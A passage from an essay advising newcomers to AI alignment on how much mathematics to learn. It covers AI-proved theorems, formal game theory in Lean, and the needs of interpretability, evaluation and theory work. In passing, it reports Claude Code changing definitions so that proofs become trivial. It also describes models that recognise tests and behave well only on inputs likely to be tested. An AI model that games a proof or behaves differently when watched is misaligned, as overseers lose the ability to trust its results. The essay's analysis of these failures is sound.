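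|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 23 months | 5 months | 4.6 times |
| 3 years | 35 months | 17 months | 2.1 times |
| 5 years | 59 months | 41 months | 1.4 times |
| 10 years | 119 months | 101 months | 1.2 times |

This comparison leaves out what the first student learns while working, which makes starting early look worse than it is. It also leaves out problems that the first student could not solve with any number of extra months.

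*A note about differential technological development* distinguishes work that many people can do at once, such as studying the mind of an existing AI system, from work that has to be done in sequence. Finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is mostly sequential, so adding researchers late does little to speed it up. Someone who expects AI timelines of only two or three years therefore has less reason to begin a long theoretical education, even if the problem needs theory.

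Theorists can also learn mathematics as they need it. Levine advises mathematicians to choose an open problem stated in mathematical language they already know, reduce it to the simplest interesting case and start proving things. One first step he suggests is to write a program that searches for proofs in a weak logical system, give it two agents like FairBot, and tabulate how long the proofs must be before the agents cooperate. A student who did this would soon discover which parts of logic the problem requires.

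### What changes when AI systems prove theorems

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, as they record in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

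In October, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Anthropic had published a separate refutation by a Claude model in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each on three variables. It stated that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that many proofs that other problems are hard assumed this hypothesis or a stronger version, so they no longer support that conclusion.

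The main theorems of alignment theory don't seem to depend on the assumption that some problem takes exponential time. The proof that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE doesn't use it, and neither do the proofs about logical induction and FairBot's cooperation. The problem of obfuscated arguments needs factoring to be hard in practice. Mathematicians already knew factoring algorithms that take less than exponential time, but such algorithms can still be far too slow. One that took 2^√n steps would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps for n = 10,000.

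Claims that nobody can feasibly verify AI safety need more care. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) states that for sufficiently expressive systems, verification "requires exponential time and is coNP-complete". Being coNP-complete means that verification is among the hardest problems where a "no" has evidence that is quick to check, such as an input that makes the system misbehave. The refutation doesn't affect a proof of completeness, but completeness alone doesn't imply exponential time, even if P and NP differ. Some exponential bounds need no unproved assumption, such as those for a verifier that can only try inputs one at a time. Any bound that rests on 3-SAT taking exponential time has now lost that support, so anyone who cites an exponential bound should check which assumptions it depends on.

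AI systems have also worked directly on alignment theory. Lorell used language models in 2026 to prove the conjecture about natural latents. That year, Levine asked GPT-5.6 Sol to check some open problems, and it found a gap in the published proof of Critch's version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited resources. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July, and a version of the theorem now has a proof in Lean.

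Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, wrote the definitions and the statements of their theorems, while agents built on Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean in about two months. Their main result answers an open question about two programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. DupocBot, a version of FairBot, defects unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds such a proof that its opponent will defect. The argument about what they do when they meet is short:

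1. In the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues use, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout any proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
2. The swap also turns each program into the other. A proof that CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot therefore becomes a proof that DupocBot defects against CupodBot. So either both programs find the proof they are looking for, or neither does.
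3. If both did, DupocBot would cooperate, although CupodBot had a proof that it would defect. This is impossible, because the system proves only true statements.
4. So neither finds a proof. DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

The first step depends on a choice of definitions. The people who posed the question had not specified a proof system, so Duclaux and colleagues chose one that treats the two actions symmetrically. They included a mirror image of one axiom so that swapping the actions would never change a proof's length. If they had written 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, the step could have failed, because arithmetic does not treat 0 and 1 alike.

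### Definitions and relevance

Alignment theory has few exact conjectures like the Riemann hypothesis, which was stated more than 160 years ago without a proof. *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a mathematician's grant proposal on Manifund, argues that the field lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs, and points out that nobody has a good mathematical definition of a "safe" AI system.

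Stating a conjecture precisely can take a lot of work, as the Alignment Research Center found. Its researchers believe that every very surprising mathematical fact has an explanation, and *A computational no-coincidence principle* describes how they tried to make this exact for circuits. They first considered circuits that output 1 on every input. But this property needs no explanation, because many random circuits have it and one can check it fairly well by trying a few inputs. They then considered circuits that never output all zeros. Trying a few inputs is not a good check for this property, but many random circuits still have it.

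The version they settled on uses reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. Suppose a circuit has 30 input bits and 30 output bits. About a million inputs end in ten zeros, and if the circuit behaves randomly, about 1,000 of them should have outputs that also end in ten zeros. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if none did. The conjecture is that a fast checker exists that accepts every circuit where none do, when given a suitable short explanation, but rejects 99% of random circuits whatever explanation it receives.

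If an AI system refuted the conjecture, ARC's researchers might lose confidence that neural networks are explainable in their sense and change direction. They would first have to decide whether the refutation had exposed a flaw in the idea behind the conjecture or only in its wording, and they could not determine that from a Lean proof.

A correct proof can also prove the wrong thing. The grant applicant has seen Claude Code change definitions to make a theorem easier to prove. In the cold-store example, where the weather can change the temperature by one degree an hour, an AI system could make the safety proof trivial by defining the weather's effect as zero, and Lean would accept it. The applicant therefore wants people to write the definitions, theorem statements and small checks themselves, and leave most of the proofs to AI. One suitable check would be to prove that a store starting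 at its target can become 4 degrees too warm within eight hours, which would be false if the weather's effect had been set to zero.

Someone also has to judge whether a theorem applies to real systems. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can change its behaviour without changing what the other can observe, reading each other's code adds no new stable outcomes, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma both defect. A model that recognises tests may be able to do this, by behaving well on every input another agent might try and differently on other inputs. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given pair of models can do so.

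AI has reduced the value of being able to carry out a long technical proof more than the value of understanding what a theorem assumes. Students should still prove some things themselves, since this is probably how most people learn to notice a missing condition or a definition that makes a theorem vacuous. AI also makes it easier to learn mathematics as it is needed, because a student who needs one theorem from combinatorics can ask a model to explain it and apply it to their case.

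Planning a career on the assumption that only people can choose problems would be risky. Levine reports that Claude Fable 5 wrote about 200 pages of open problems in one night, and that the problems that passed an audit by another model became the first entries in a public list. Experimental work is not safe from automation either. Anthropic reports that AI agents found a way to reduce alignment failures that worked better than ideas from experienced researchers. In *Scientific American*, Peter Hall quotes an academic who says the work AI can automate is the kind she would normally give to graduate students. If supervisors stop giving students such tasks, newcomers will need other ways to practise.

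### Three newcomers

*The interpretability researcher* should learn the linear algebra, probability and calculus on Nanda and Smith's list, learn to program, and begin experiments within weeks. Further mathematics can wait for a question that needs it. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a sparse autoencoder has found a network's real features will soon come across compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a few measurements. Its theorems assume that she knows the directions in which the network stores its features, but those are what she is trying to find. A related theory, dictionary learning, covers unknown directions, but its classical results assume that features appear in well-mixed combinations, and in real networks some features regularly appear together. An AI system can explain the proofs, but she has to recognise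 that her data don't meet their assumptions. Those who enjoy mathematics have some reason to learn more before applying for a fellowship, since MATS mentors in interpretability seemed to prefer applicants who were good at it.

*The evaluator* should learn statistics first, particularly intervals for rare events, paired comparisons and clustered data. She can learn the main methods in a few weeks, and can put off logic, topology and category theory indefinitely. Statistics is most useful before the evaluation starts. Suppose she has time for 1,000 runs, and results from the same scenario have a correlation of 0.3. With 50 scenarios and 20 runs of each, the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 times what independent runs would give, so the evaluation provides about as much information as 150 independent runs. With 500 scenarios and two runs of each, it provides as much as about 770. An AI system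 can do this calculation instantly, but it may not unless she asks, and she has to decide what counts as a separate scenario. She can practise by recalculating intervals from the counts in published system cards.

*The theorist* has the most reason to learn mathematics broadly. She should take introductory courses in several fields and study one in depth, such as learning theory or complexity theory. This will probably take a year or more if she doesn't already have a mathematical degree. She should work on a small problem from the first month, preferably with a mentor. She should also learn enough Lean to read definitions and theorem statements, and enough machine learning to train a small network and check whether a theorem's assumptions hold for it.

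Levine poses a problem that uses all of this, a one-dimensional version of the coin game. A two-layer network learns to imitate perfect play, and the coin is at the right-hand end in all but a small fraction of the training games. The question is how likely the network is to learn "move right" instead of "go to the coin". For linear models the answer is known, and depends on how the inputs are encoded. For ordinary networks it is still unknown, even with only two hidden neurons.

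A theorist who expects AI to transform the field within two or three years should probably skip most of the foundational mathematics and join an existing group, where other people have already chosen the problems. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, for example, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he has a three-year grant to build such a group at the University of Texas at Austin.
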